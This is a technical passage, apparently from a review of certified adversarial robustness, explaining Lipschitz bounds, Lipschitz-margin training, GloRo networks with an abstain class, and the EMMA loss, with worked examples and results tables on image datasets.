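A global bound uses one set of layer norms for the whole network, but a local bound needs a separate set for every image because the deleted rows and columns differ between images. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, one training epoch took 69.8 seconds with their local method, 26.0 seconds with BCP and 6.5 seconds with Leino and colleagues' global method.

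Most of the memory use comes from how these methods estimate spectral norms. They use power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector until it converges to the direction the matrix stretches most. Because weights change little between training steps, a program can save each layer's last vector and continue from it with only a few iterations. Local bounds require saving a vector for every layer and every training image. For the network in the table, the layer sizes imply more than 100,000 numbers per image, or over five billion for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Huang and colleagues note that the vectors can be stored at low precision because they are only starting points.

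Starting from random vectors avoids the storage but needs more iterations. With two iterations, certified accuracy was the 54.3% reported above when starting from saved vectors, but 0.5% when starting from random ones, although clean accuracy in the latter case was 76.7%. Power iteration underestimates the norm when it stops too early, and training had used these underestimates. Five iterations from random vectors gave 46.0% certified accuracy, and ten gave 51.6%.

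At test time the norms have to converge, which took an average of 137 iterations for one of the layers. Huang and colleagues skip this computation for most images. The global bound already certified 51.0% of the test set, and another 35.2% were either misclassified or successfully attacked, so no valid bound could certify them as correct. Only the remaining 13.8% needed a local bound, and checking the entire test set took about seven minutes.

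### Semidefinite programming and newer local bounds

Multiplying reduced norms, like the product bound, ignores how the layers interact. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization over matrices, can bound all the layers jointly. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes one such method, LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019.

LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of an activation function stays between two limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. If a ReLU's input changes by p and its output by q, then q lies between 0 and p, so

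q · (p − q) ≥ 0.

The method gives each unit's inequality a non-negative weight. It then searches for weights that prove the smallest possible t for which

‖change in output‖² ≤ t · ‖change in input‖².

The square root of t is then a valid Lipschitz bound, but it can exceed the true constant because the proof covers every pattern of active and inactive units at once.

The main obstacle to computing tighter bounds is network size. Huang and colleagues note that semidefinite programs are hard to run in parallel or to differentiate, which typically confines them to small, already trained networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes mixed-integer programs that compute the exact local constant of a ReLU network, but only for small networks. It also describes CLEVER, which estimates the local constant from a sample of gradients. This estimate can be closer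 to the true constant than a proven bound, but it does not give a certificate because the sample may miss the steepest point.

Recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for joint bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) replaces the single large semidefinite program with a compositional method and uses information about the input region to tighten the result. Its bounds remain strict upper bounds and approach the steepness of the network at the input as the region shrinks. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) starts from bound propagation and aims to match the tightness of semidefinite programming.

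Restricting the inputs does not always help much. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) applied a semidefinite program to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. On a simulated system of connected tanks, their general bound was already reasonably tight, and adding known limits on the inputs improved it only modestly.

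### Whether a global constant could do as well

Computing local Lipschitz bounds would be unnecessary if training could produce networks whose local and global Lipschitz constants were the same. Leino and colleagues proved that such a function exists for any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify at radius ε.

The cells in their construction, each containing the points closest to one input, form a Voronoi tessellation. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest wall between cells with different predictions. For two classes, the score is

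g(x) = d(x)/ε or −d(x)/ε,

with the sign given by the prediction for the cell that contains x. This is a signed distance divided by ε, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε.

Every input in the set is more than ε from these walls. A point on a wall is equally far from two inputs with different predictions, and no other input in the set is closer to it. As explained earlier, those two inputs are more than 2ε apart. By the triangle inequality, their distances to the wall point sum to more than 2ε, so each is more than ε away, as is every other input in the set. The score therefore has a size greater than 1 at each input in the set, and dividing that size by the constant 1/ε gives a certified radius greater than ε.

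With more than two classes, the construction depends on class-pair bounds. Leino and colleagues give each class its own logit, which equals d(x)/ε in that class's cells and zero elsewhere. The difference between any two logits then has Lipschitz constant at most 1/ε, so the class-pair certificate equals d(x). Adding separate bounds of 1/ε for the two logits would certify only d(x)/2, and the √2 formula would certify about 0.71 d(x).

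Leino and colleagues conclude that a local bound does not raise the highest certified accuracy achievable on a given dataset. This holds for a finite set of inputs known in advance. The constructed function classifies each point like its nearest neighbour in that set, so the theorem does not imply accuracy on new images. As noted earlier, a computed bound may also be too loose, a caveat that Leino and colleagues credit to Huster and colleagues (2018).

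Trained networks have not reached the ideal of uniform steepness. Leino and colleagues computed a global bound of 15.8 for their CIFAR-10 network, but the steepest slopes they found near test images averaged 3.7. They still argue that a global bound can be enough in practice, because their network had higher certified accuracy than BCP, which uses local information. However, their network used MaxMin, while BCP's used ReLU. Leino and colleagues report that their method also matches or beats BCP when both use ReLU, but in Huang and colleagues' comparison their method was two points behind.

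Leino and colleagues suggest keeping methods that need more computation as a fallback for inputs that the global bound cannot certify. Huang and colleagues' test procedure does this by computing local bounds only for images that the global bound cannot certify and for which an attack finds no adversarial example.

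## Lipschitz-margin training by raising the rival logits

A global Lipschitz bound certifies useful radii only if the margins are large compared with the bound, and an ordinary training loss doesn't penalize a large bound. Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the loss depend on the bound as well as on the logits. The method needs only a computable, differentiable bound, so it also works with layers that are not 1-Lipschitz by design.

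### The algorithm

The user first chooses a training radius c. By the √2 formula, the network certifies a correct prediction at c when the true logit exceeds every rival by √2 · c · L. Each training step builds this condition into the loss:

1. Run a batch of images through the network to get their logits.
2. Estimate L from the current weights.
3. Add √2 · c · L to every logit except the true class's.
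4. Compute the ordinary loss from the altered logits and update the weights.

After the addition, the true class has the largest logit only if the network's prediction is correct and certified at c, so a correct but uncertified prediction counts as a mistake. Tsuzuku and colleagues conclude that a procedure that normally maximizes the number of correctly classified training images will now maximize the number certified at c. At test time the network uses its ordinary logits.

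In the three-class example, the logits are 1.30, 0.90 and 0.20, class 1 is correct, and L is √1.5. With c = 72/255, step 3 adds 0.489 to the second and third logits. Class 2 rises to 1.389 and overtakes class 1, while class 3 rises to 0.689. The cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's softmax probability, rises from 0.695 to 0.969, although the original prediction is correct. The input's certified radius by the √2 formula is 0.231, less than the required 0.282.

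Class-pair bounds can replace the √2 formula in step 3. The amount added to each rival logit is then L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ · c, which is 0.282 for class 2 and 0.399 for class 3. Class 1 still has the largest logit after these additions at this training radius, and the cross-entropy is 0.869. The loss is well above zero because cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin widens, even after the certified radius reaches c.

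### Two ways to lower the loss

Adding the same amount to every rival multiplies all their terms in the softmax by the same factor. For one image, the cross-entropy becomes

log(1 + exp(√2 · c · L) · S),

where S is the sum of exp(f_j(x) − f_y(x)) over all rivals j. Training can lower this loss by widening the gaps between the true logit and its rivals, which reduces S, or by reducing L. In the example, widening both gaps by 0.1 would lower the loss by about 0.06. Reducing L by 0.1 without changing the logits would lower it by about 0.025.

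Ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + S), which does not contain the Lipschitz constant L and can even fall when L grows. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten leaves the example's certified radius unchanged but lowers ordinary cross-entropy from 0.695 to 0.018. Lipschitz-margin training then adds 4.89 to each rival logit instead of 0.489, and its loss rises from 0.969 to 1.235.

A penalty on L alone has the opposite weakness. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that a final scaling layer can make L as small as we like without changing any prediction. Their loss does not reward such scaling by itself, because the margin shrinks along with L.

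Subtracting √2 · c · L from the true logit would give the same loss as adding it to all the rivals, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. In a network with L fixed at 1, the amount subtracted is the constant √2 · c.

### One step of power iteration per update

The weights change at every update, so estimating L has to take little compute. Tsuzuku and colleagues use the product bound, and where a residual network sums two branches, they add the branches' Lipschitz constants. They estimate each linear layer's spectral norm with a single step of power iteration.

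The program keeps a vector u for each layer. It scales u to length 1, applies the layer's matrix W, and uses the length of Wu as its estimate of W's spectral norm. The next vector should be WᵀWu, which points closer to the direction that W stretches most. Because WᵀWu is also the gradient of ½‖Wu‖² with respect to u, the backward pass that computes the weight updates can supply its direction without separate code for the transpose of a convolution. This adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch.

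Suppose a matrix triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and u starts out pointing equally along both. The first estimate of the matrix's norm is 2.15. One step turns u almost entirely towards the first coordinate, and the next estimate is 2.999, close to the true value of 3. Matrices whose largest singular values are nearly equal need more steps. Saving u between updates spreads these steps over training.

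The estimate is also differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can use its gradient to reduce the stretch in the direction of u. The cross-entropy balances this reduction against any loss of margin. An estimate slightly below the true norm does little harm during training, unlike at test time.

Power iteration can get stuck on normalization layers. Batch normalization multiplies each channel by its own factor, so its matrix is diagonal. Once u has only one nonzero entry, the other entries stay zero, even if training later makes another channel's factor the largest. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a small perturbation to u at every step to prevent this. They can also treat a convolution and the normalization after it as a single linear operation, which gives one joint norm instead of the product of two norms.

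### When constant functions win

Training with a larger c aims for larger certificates, but it also penalizes a large Lipschitz constant L more heavily. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become an optimal solution when c is extremely large. A constant function has L = 0, so training adds nothing to the rival logits, but the function cannot distinguish between classes.

The two-class network with logits L · s/√2 and −L · s/√2 shows where the change happens. Here s is the signed distance to the decision boundary. For a correctly classified image at distance d, the margin is √2 · L · d, and after the addition the gap is

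√2 · L · (d − c).

If every image lies at distance d from the boundary and c is smaller than d, increasing L drives the loss towards zero. If c is larger than d, increasing L raises the loss, so the best choice is L = 0, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. When distances vary and the boundary is fixed, the best L is zero once c reaches the average distance, counting misclassified images as negative distances. When c is below that average, images closer to the boundary than c pull L down and images farther away push it up.

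A low L alone does not show that training has succeeded, because L would also shrink in such a collapse, along with the logits. With ten equally common classes, the loss would level off near log 10, or about 2.303, and clean accuracy would fall towards 10%.

The collapse can also be partial. In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on two interleaved crescents of points using the loss of Leino and colleagues, which also multiplies a training radius by a Lipschitz bound. When they set the radius too large for the gap between the crescents, the decision boundary became almost straight and cut through both classes.

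Early in training, the network still misclassifies many images, and reducing L is an easy way to reduce the loss. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that strong regularization at this stage could make training unstable, so they start with a small c and increase it linearly to its target over the first five epochs.

They also scale back the addition for images that the network cannot yet certify. The scaling factor is

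margin / (√2 · c · L),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A misclassified image has a negative margin and gets no addition, so the loss for it is ordinary cross-entropy. For a correct but uncertified image, the addition equals the margin, which raises the runner-up to an exact tie with the true class. In the three-class example, the factor is 0.818, the addition is 0.40 instead of 0.489, and the loss is 0.915 instead of 0.969. An image already certified at c gets the full addition.

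The program treats this factor as a constant when it computes gradients. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain that a similar rule in their own loss needs the same treatment. If the gradient also passed through the factor, the raised rival logit would be a copy of the true logit, and the loss could no longer push the two apart.

### Certified radii on a small network

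Tsuzuku and colleagues first tested their method on a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which sorts 28 × 28 greyscale images into ten classes. Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The original radius guarantees that the prediction stays the same when nine pixels each change by one brightness level, and the new one guarantees this for any change to a single pixel, even from black to white. The new median is also slightly larger than 0.97, the typical size of a successful attack on the ordinary network.

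Much of the improvement came from a tighter bound on L, as the looseness factors given earlier show when set side by side.

| Step | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| From the product bound to the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| From the global to the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| From the local constant's certificate to the attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Because the loss includes the product bound, training favors weights that make the bound small. For a given bound, a network gets a larger margin when its layers all stretch the same direction than when they stretch different directions. This may explain why the first factor fell so far.

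These factors rest on estimates of the true constants. For each image, Tsuzuku and colleagues added 100 small random perturbations and used the steepest gradient they found as the local constant. They used the largest local constant as the global one. Neither estimate can exceed the true constant, so the first factor may overstate how loose the product bound is, and the errors in the second may partly cancel. In the third, an underestimated local constant makes the factor too small, while an attack that misses the smallest perturbation makes it too large.

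The certificates were weaker for L∞ perturbations. An L2 radius of 1.02 covers an L∞ radius of only 0.036 on a 28 × 28 image. Kolter and Wong had already certified an L∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images with the same network, although their method required far more computation.

### A deeper network on house numbers

The second test trained a wide residual network with 16 layers on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their method with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and with two methods that restrain the layers' norms. Parseval networks push the weight matrices towards orthogonality, and spectral norm regularization penalizes their largest singular values. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under Carlini and Wagner's attack at three L2 perturbation sizes.

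| L2 size of the attack | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.38% | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% |
| 0.2 | 86.90% | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% |
| 0.5 | 55.11% | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% |
| 1.0 | 17.69% | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% |

Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised accuracy under attacks of size 0.2 by at least 13 points. The two norm-based methods did no better overall than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because neither method enlarges the margins, and because the batch normalization layers, which their own bound includes, can cancel the effect of restraining the weights by scaling the values back up.

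The attack results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the attack ran for 100 iterations without random restarts. The certified guarantees were much weaker, with a median certified radius of 0.029, about a fifth of 36/255 and a seventh of the smallest attack in the table. This was still more than the other three methods could certify on a network of this size.

The training radius in this experiment was 0.01. In a further run, Tsuzuku and colleagues raised it to 0.1 and replaced some of the network's convolutions with a combination of average pooling and convolution. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%. Because both the training radius and the architecture changed, the run does not isolate the effect of c, but the direction of the drop is consistent with the constant-function argument.

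### What later methods kept and replaced

The certificate has lasted longer than the training method. Xu still treats margin/(√2 · L) as the standard certificate, but with a local bound instead of the product bound. Leino and colleagues, among others, continued to use global bounds and saved power-iteration vectors. They regard Lipschitz-margin training as the closest predecessor of their method, but cite a 2020 comparison by Lee, Lee and Park in which it certified fewer images than methods based on local bounds or on Wong and colleagues' bound propagation.

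Leino and colleagues changed step 3 by leaving the rival logits unchanged and appending one extra logit, set by the rival that comes closest to overtaking the predicted class. They object that raising every rival also penalizes classes whose decision boundaries are far from the image. Softmax gives low logits little weight, but with hundreds of classes the small terms can add up.

Hu and colleagues went back to raising every rival because, with many classes, the closest rival keeps changing during training, and a loss that pushes away one rival at a time may undo its earlier progress. Their loss, EMMA, uses class-pair bounds and gives each rival its own radius, which is the radius already certified against that class, limited to the range from 0 to ε. When a rival's logit is above the true class's, EMMA cancels only that rival's addition, whereas Tsuzuku and colleagues' loss cancels every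 addition because its scaling factor is the same for all rivals.

On their main architecture, Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with a version of Leino and colleagues' loss. EMMA raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but by 1.5 points on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The benefit of raising every rival logit therefore seems to depend on the number of classes.

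Other researchers removed the need for training to shrink L. Many build 1-Lipschitz layers, which leaves only the margin to improve. Losch and colleagues let L vary but divide the logits by it inside the loss. They argue that shrinking L also squeezes the logits into a narrow range, where the softmax cannot separate the classes sharply and some images remain too close to the boundary. After the division, a network with a large L can have the same loss as one with a small L if its margins are proportionally larger. They still add a light penalty on L, because pushing the logits apart tends to increase it.

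## Globally robust networks and the abstain class

Lipschitz-margin training builds the certificate into the loss, but the trained network still labels every input, certified or not. Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks (GloRo Nets) build the certificate into the network by adding an output for an abstain class, written ⊥. The network returns ⊥ instead of a label when the Lipschitz bound cannot certify that label at a chosen radius ε.

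### Global robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an input if no perturbation of size ε or less changes its prediction there. A classifier can have this property at every input only if it gives every input the same label, which would make it useless. If it labels one input "cat" and another "dog", the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The label must change during at least one step, so the classifier is not locally robust at either end of that step.

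Leino and colleagues therefore let the classifier withhold its label between the classes. They call a classifier F ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ at most ε apart,

F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

Inputs with different labels must then be more than ε apart, with only abstentions in between. *Position* (2025) describes this as replacing an infinitely thin decision boundary with a margin at least ε wide. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so the property is useful only if the classifier is also accurate. Ideally, the classifier abstains only where there are no real images.

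### The ⊥ logit

Let y be the class with the largest ordinary logit for an input x, and let K_i be a Lipschitz bound on logit i. The ⊥ logit f_⊥(x) is the largest value, over all rivals i, of

f_i(x) + (K_y + K_i) · ε.

The formula takes each rival class's logit and adds the largest amount by which the gap between that class and class y can shrink within a distance of ε. The ordinary logits stay the same.

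Suppose that the extended network predicts a class other than ⊥. That class must be y, because f_⊥(x) is at least as large as every rival's logit. It follows that f_y(x) is greater than f_⊥(x), so for every rival i

f_y(x) − f_i(x) > (K_y + K_i) · ε.

No perturbation of size ε or less can shrink this gap by more than the right-hand side, so class y keeps the largest logit and the prediction is certified at ε. The proof covers the mathematics but not its implementation, and Brau and colleagues report that other researchers later found exploitable flaws in the reference code.

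The same argument works with a class-pair bound in place of K_y + K_i. In the three-class example, with logits of 1.30, 0.90 and 0.20, the choice of bound decides whether the network answers at ε = 72/255 (about 0.2824):

- With separate logit bounds, class 2 gives 0.90 + 2 · 0.2824 ≈ 1.465 and class 3 gives 0.765. The ⊥ logit is 1.465, which exceeds 1.30, so the network abstains.
- With class-pair bounds, class 2 gives 0.90 + 0.2824 ≈ 1.182 and class 3 gives 0.20 + √2 · 0.2824 ≈ 0.599. The ⊥ logit is 1.182, so the network predicts class 1 with a certificate.

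The comparison with ⊥ is equivalent to checking that the certified radius exceeds ε, but the extra logit makes it possible to train the network for robustness with an ordinary classification loss.

### Why half the radius is enough

A network built with radius ε/2 is ε-globally robust. Every input it labels is certified at radius ε/2, and the certified neighbourhoods of inputs with different labels cannot overlap. Two inputs with different labels are therefore more than ε apart, as global robustness requires.

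By the same argument, a network built with the full ε is 2ε-globally robust. It separates the classes twice as widely as ε-global robustness requires and abstains more often. In the example, separate logit bounds at 36/255 give a ⊥ logit of about 1.182, so this network predicts class 1 and is globally robust at 72/255.

Suppose an attacker perturbs an image by at most ε and a system receives only the perturbed version. If the network built with ε labels that version, the original network would have given the unperturbed image the same label, because the unperturbed image lies inside the certified ball around the perturbed one. This holds even if the unperturbed image has no certificate of its own. The network built with ε/2 guarantees only that the two versions never receive conflicting labels, so one of them may still get ⊥.

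Neither construction prevents an attacker from causing an abstention. A small change can move an image from a labelled region into the ⊥ region next to it, and the definition allows this.

### Training with a class that is never correct

To train a GloRo Net, Leino and colleagues add ⊥ to the list of classes, never mark it as the correct answer, and minimize ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs. As in Lipschitz-margin training, a correct but uncertified prediction counts as a mistake, and training can reduce the loss by lowering the network's Lipschitz bound or by widening the margins.

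With class-pair bounds at radius 72/255, the example's class logits are 1.30, 0.90 and 0.20, and the ⊥ logit is 1.182. If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy is 1.062, compared with 0.695 without ⊥. Raising both rival logits by their class-pair amounts, instead of adding ⊥, gave 0.869. The GloRo loss is higher here because it counts class 2 twice, once through its own logit and once through ⊥.

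The GloRo loss also concentrates more on the rival closest to overtaking the predicted class than the loss that raises every rival does. The rate at which a loss changes with a rival's logit determines how strongly a training step pushes that logit down. With ⊥, this rate is 0.539 for class 2 and 0.115 for class 3. When training raises every rival, the rates are 0.373 and 0.208.

The two methods also differ when the network is wrong. Tsuzuku and colleagues raise every logit except the true class's, but the ⊥ logit depends on the predicted class, so the true class can be the one that determines it. If class 2 were correct in the example, f_⊥ would be the true logit plus 0.282, and pushing f_⊥ down would also push the true logit down. The true logit would still rise overall, but at a rate of 0.461 instead of the 0.665 of ordinary cross-entropy.

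Leino and colleagues got better results with a second loss, modelled on an adversarial training method called TRADES. It separates correctness from robustness:

loss = cross-entropy of the original network + λ · (divergence between the outputs with and without ⊥).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The original TRADES searches for a perturbation that changes the output, so it underestimates the worst case. The GloRo version overestimates it, because the Lipschitz bound allows for changes that may not be possible.

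Leino and colleagues write the divergence with the extended network first. By the usual definition, that divergence is infinite, because the original network gives ⊥ no probability. The divergence in the opposite order is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of ⊥. The loss with λ = 1 is then the cross-entropy over all the outputs, and a larger λ puts more weight on avoiding ⊥. In the example, q is 0.307 and the divergence is 0.367. Adding this to 0.695 gives the 1.062 found above.

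λ was 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and rose from 1.2 to 10 during training on Tiny ImageNet. For ReLU networks, replacing the other loss with the TRADES-style loss raised certified accuracy from 49.3% to 51.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.2% to 15.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 and 3.9 points, respectively.

### Certified accuracy and training cost

The table compares GloRo Nets with Wong and colleagues' bound propagation and BCP. The radius is 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on the other two datasets. A radius of 1.58 covers turning any two black pixels white. Training time is the reported time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs, and memory is the peak use per image in a batch.

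| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time | Memory per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GloRo | 97.0% | 62.8% | 19 minutes | 2.7 MB |
| MNIST | BCP | 92.4% | 47.9% | 43 minutes | 12.6 MB |
| MNIST | Wong and colleagues | 88.1% | 44.5% | 2.3 hours | 84.0 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 1.5 hours | 3.6 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 2.6 hours | 12.7 MB |
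| CIFAR-10 | Wong and colleagues | 60.1% | 50.9% | 8.6 hours | 100.9 MB |
| Tiny ImageNet | GloRo | 35.5% | 22.4% | 9.0 hours | 10.4 MB |
| Tiny ImageNet | BCP | 28.8% | 20.1% | 22.6 hours | 715.2 MB |

Wong and colleagues' method ran out of memory on Tiny ImageNet. Its times come from a different graphics card, so the speed comparison is approximate. On CIFAR-10, a GloRo epoch took about four times as long as an ordinary one. The whole run took almost 27 times as long, because the GloRo Net trained for 800 epochs and the ordinary network for 115.

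The lead over earlier work is smaller than the table suggests. Leino and colleagues claim to beat the previous best certified accuracy on MNIST at 1.58, which they credit to BCP, by about 15 points. Their appendix lists the 1-Lipschitz networks of Li and colleagues, which they learned of only after finishing their own work. Those networks reached a certified accuracy of 56.7% on MNIST, six points below the GloRo Net, and 58.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly above it. Lipschitz-margin training reached only 40.6% and 38.1%, though the figures in the list come from different papers with different architectures.

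Much of the lead also comes from using MaxMin instead of the ReLU used by rival methods. With ReLU and the better of the two losses, GloRo certified 51.9% on MNIST, still four points above BCP, and 51.0% on CIFAR-10, level with BCP. On Tiny ImageNet it certified only 15.6%, against BCP's 20.1%, so the claim that GloRo matches or beats its rivals even with ReLU does not hold there.

The computed Lipschitz bounds could be somewhat tighter. On CIFAR-10, the global bound was 15.8, while the steepest slope Leino and colleagues found by searching was 11.0. If 11.0 were the true constant, using it as the bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64% without changing the network. The same method of computing the bound gave about 12 million for an ordinarily trained network.

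GloRo training has also been used outside classification. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies it to networks that reconstruct images sent over a noisy wireless channel, where the certificate is an upper limit on the average error per pixel. For the largest network, this limit was above 1 at every noise level, which is too high to be useful. Fine-tuning with a GloRo loss reduced it to 0.08 at the lowest noise level. The smallest network already had a limit of about 0.10 at that level, and fine-tuning lowered its image quality by 0.72 decibels without tightening the limit.

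### EMMA and problems with many classes

Since the ⊥ logit depends on only one rival class, the closest, each training step mainly widens the gap to that class, and earlier progress can be undone when another class becomes the closest rival. Hu and colleagues found that during the first 100 epochs, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of training images on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

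EMMA, short for Efficient Margin Maximization, avoids this by raising every rival. If y is the true class, the loss is

−log [ exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x) + ε_i · K_yi) ].

The sum runs over every class, and K_yi is the class-pair bound for classes y and i. The radius ε_i is different for each rival. It starts from the radius already certified against that rival,

κ_i = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / K_yi,

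and is limited to the range from 0 to ε. For the true class itself, ε_i is zero. Brau and colleagues describe EMMA as adjusting the offset to the runner-up only, but the definition in Hu and colleagues' paper includes every rival.

The limits work like the scaling factor in Lipschitz-margin training, but they apply to each rival separately. Each rival receives no addition, just enough to reach an exact tie, or the full addition.

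At 72/255 (about 0.282), both rivals in the three-class example get the full addition, since their certified radii, 0.40 and 0.778, are larger. EMMA's loss is then 0.869, the same as when each rival is raised by its class-pair amount. At 108/255 (about 0.424), class 2 is no longer certified. EMMA raises its logit from 0.90 to 1.30, equal to class 1's, whereas the full addition would raise it to 1.324.

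The smaller radius also weakens the penalty on the Lipschitz constant. The gradient of the loss with respect to K_yi is proportional to ε_i, so it is zero for a rival that is ahead of the true class and reduced for one that is behind but not yet certified. Hu and colleagues found that a loss using the full ε for every rival could fit the training images only with weaker data augmentation or a smaller training radius. The resulting networks had a larger gap between clean and certified accuracy than those trained with EMMA and performed worse overall, though Hu and colleagues give no figures for this comparison.

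EMMA changes only the training. At test time, Hu and colleagues still compute the ⊥ logit to decide whether a prediction is certified.

They compared the loss with the TRADES-style GloRo loss at a radius of 36/255, using two networks with 12 blocks each. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was LiResNet, their architecture with linear residual blocks, which later set accuracy records.

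| Network | Dataset | Clean, TRADES-style | Clean, EMMA | Certified, TRADES-style | Certified, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Convolutional | Tiny ImageNet | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
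| LiResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.3% |

The last certified figure appears as 30.0% in the paper's appendix, which would reduce that gain from 1.5 points to 1.2.

EMMA raised certified accuracy in all six comparisons. But on the two datasets with many classes, it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points, more than it added in certified accuracy. Some of the gain may come from a stronger emphasis on robustness rather than from more stable training. Comparing the losses at equal clean accuracy, for instance by adjusting λ in the TRADES-style loss, would separate the two explanations.

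Datasets with many classes remain difficult even with EMMA. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes at a radius of 1. From the smallest subset to the full dataset, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell by about 10%, while the robust network's clean and certified accuracy both fell by about 30%.

### What abstention means in use

An abstention means only that the network has no certificate for its prediction at ε, so the prediction may still be correct and even robust. The people who run the system can pass the input to a person, run a slower certification method, or use the predicted label without a guarantee.

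Abstentions are common on harder datasets. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) report in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that a GloRo Net abstained on 64.0% of CIFAR-100 test images at a radius of 0.141, or 36/255. It certified a correct label on 28.1% and a wrong one on the remaining 7.9%. It was therefore correct on 78% of the images it labeled, compared with a clean accuracy of 47.3% over all images. The images that a network can certify thus tend to be the ones it classifies correctly.

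Some abstentions result from the labels rather than from the network. EuroSAT is a dataset of satellite images in ten classes, such as "highway", "river" and "annual crop". Each image has one label, but a highway may run through a field or cross a river. An accurate network then gives high logits to both classes, so the margin between them is small. The GloRo Net abstained on 39% of the highway images, compared with 20% of all images.

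### Certifying a set of labels

Leino and Fredrikson relax the requirement for such cases by certifying a set of labels instead of one. A prediction is top-k robust if the k highest-scoring classes stay the same under every permitted perturbation, even if their order changes.

A prediction can be robust in the ordinary, top-1 sense without being top-k robust for a given larger k. For example, the first class may be far ahead of the others while the second and third are nearly tied. A small change can then swap the second and third classes, so the prediction is top-1 robust but not top-2 robust. Leino and Fredrikson therefore accept a certificate for any k up to a limit K. They call this relaxed top-K robustness, and every prediction that is robust in the ordinary sense satisfies it.

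To certify a set of k classes, a network must show that each member stays ahead of every class outside the set. In the three-class example, class 1 has no certificate at 108/255, because class 2 might overtake it. The set of classes 1 and 2 only has to stay ahead of class 3. Adding the class-pair allowance of √2 · 0.424 raises class 3 from 0.20 to 0.799, which is still 0.101 below class 2. The network can therefore certify that classes 1 and 2 will be the two highest, but not in which order.

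The program computes this smallest lead for every k up to K and keeps the largest result, m. It sets the ⊥ logit to the highest ordinary logit minus m, so the network abstains only when m is negative, meaning no set has a certificate. Training then works as before. The calculation doesn't need the true label, unlike an earlier top-k certificate by Jia and colleagues (2020), which tested whether the true class stayed among the top k.

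In the table, a relaxed prediction counts as certified and correct if the true label is in the largest certified set of at most K classes. Clean accuracy in those rows is top-K accuracy. The radius is again 36/255.

| Dataset | Largest set allowed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 1 | 86.2% | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | 3 | 98.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
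| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 47.3% | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 70.6% | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | 34.6% | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 53.7% | 27.7% | 44.7% |

The relaxation works best on EuroSAT, where the network certified a set of labels for 72% of the highway images on which the ordinary GloRo Net had abstained. Part of every gain comes from the easier criterion, since a set of five labels is more likely than a single label to include the right one. On Tiny ImageNet, the relaxed network abstained far less often, but only half of its certified sets contained the true label, whereas the ordinary GloRo Net was right on 62% of the images it labelled.

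There is also some evidence that the relaxed objective improves training itself. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network certified a single label for 5% of the images on which the ordinary network abstained.

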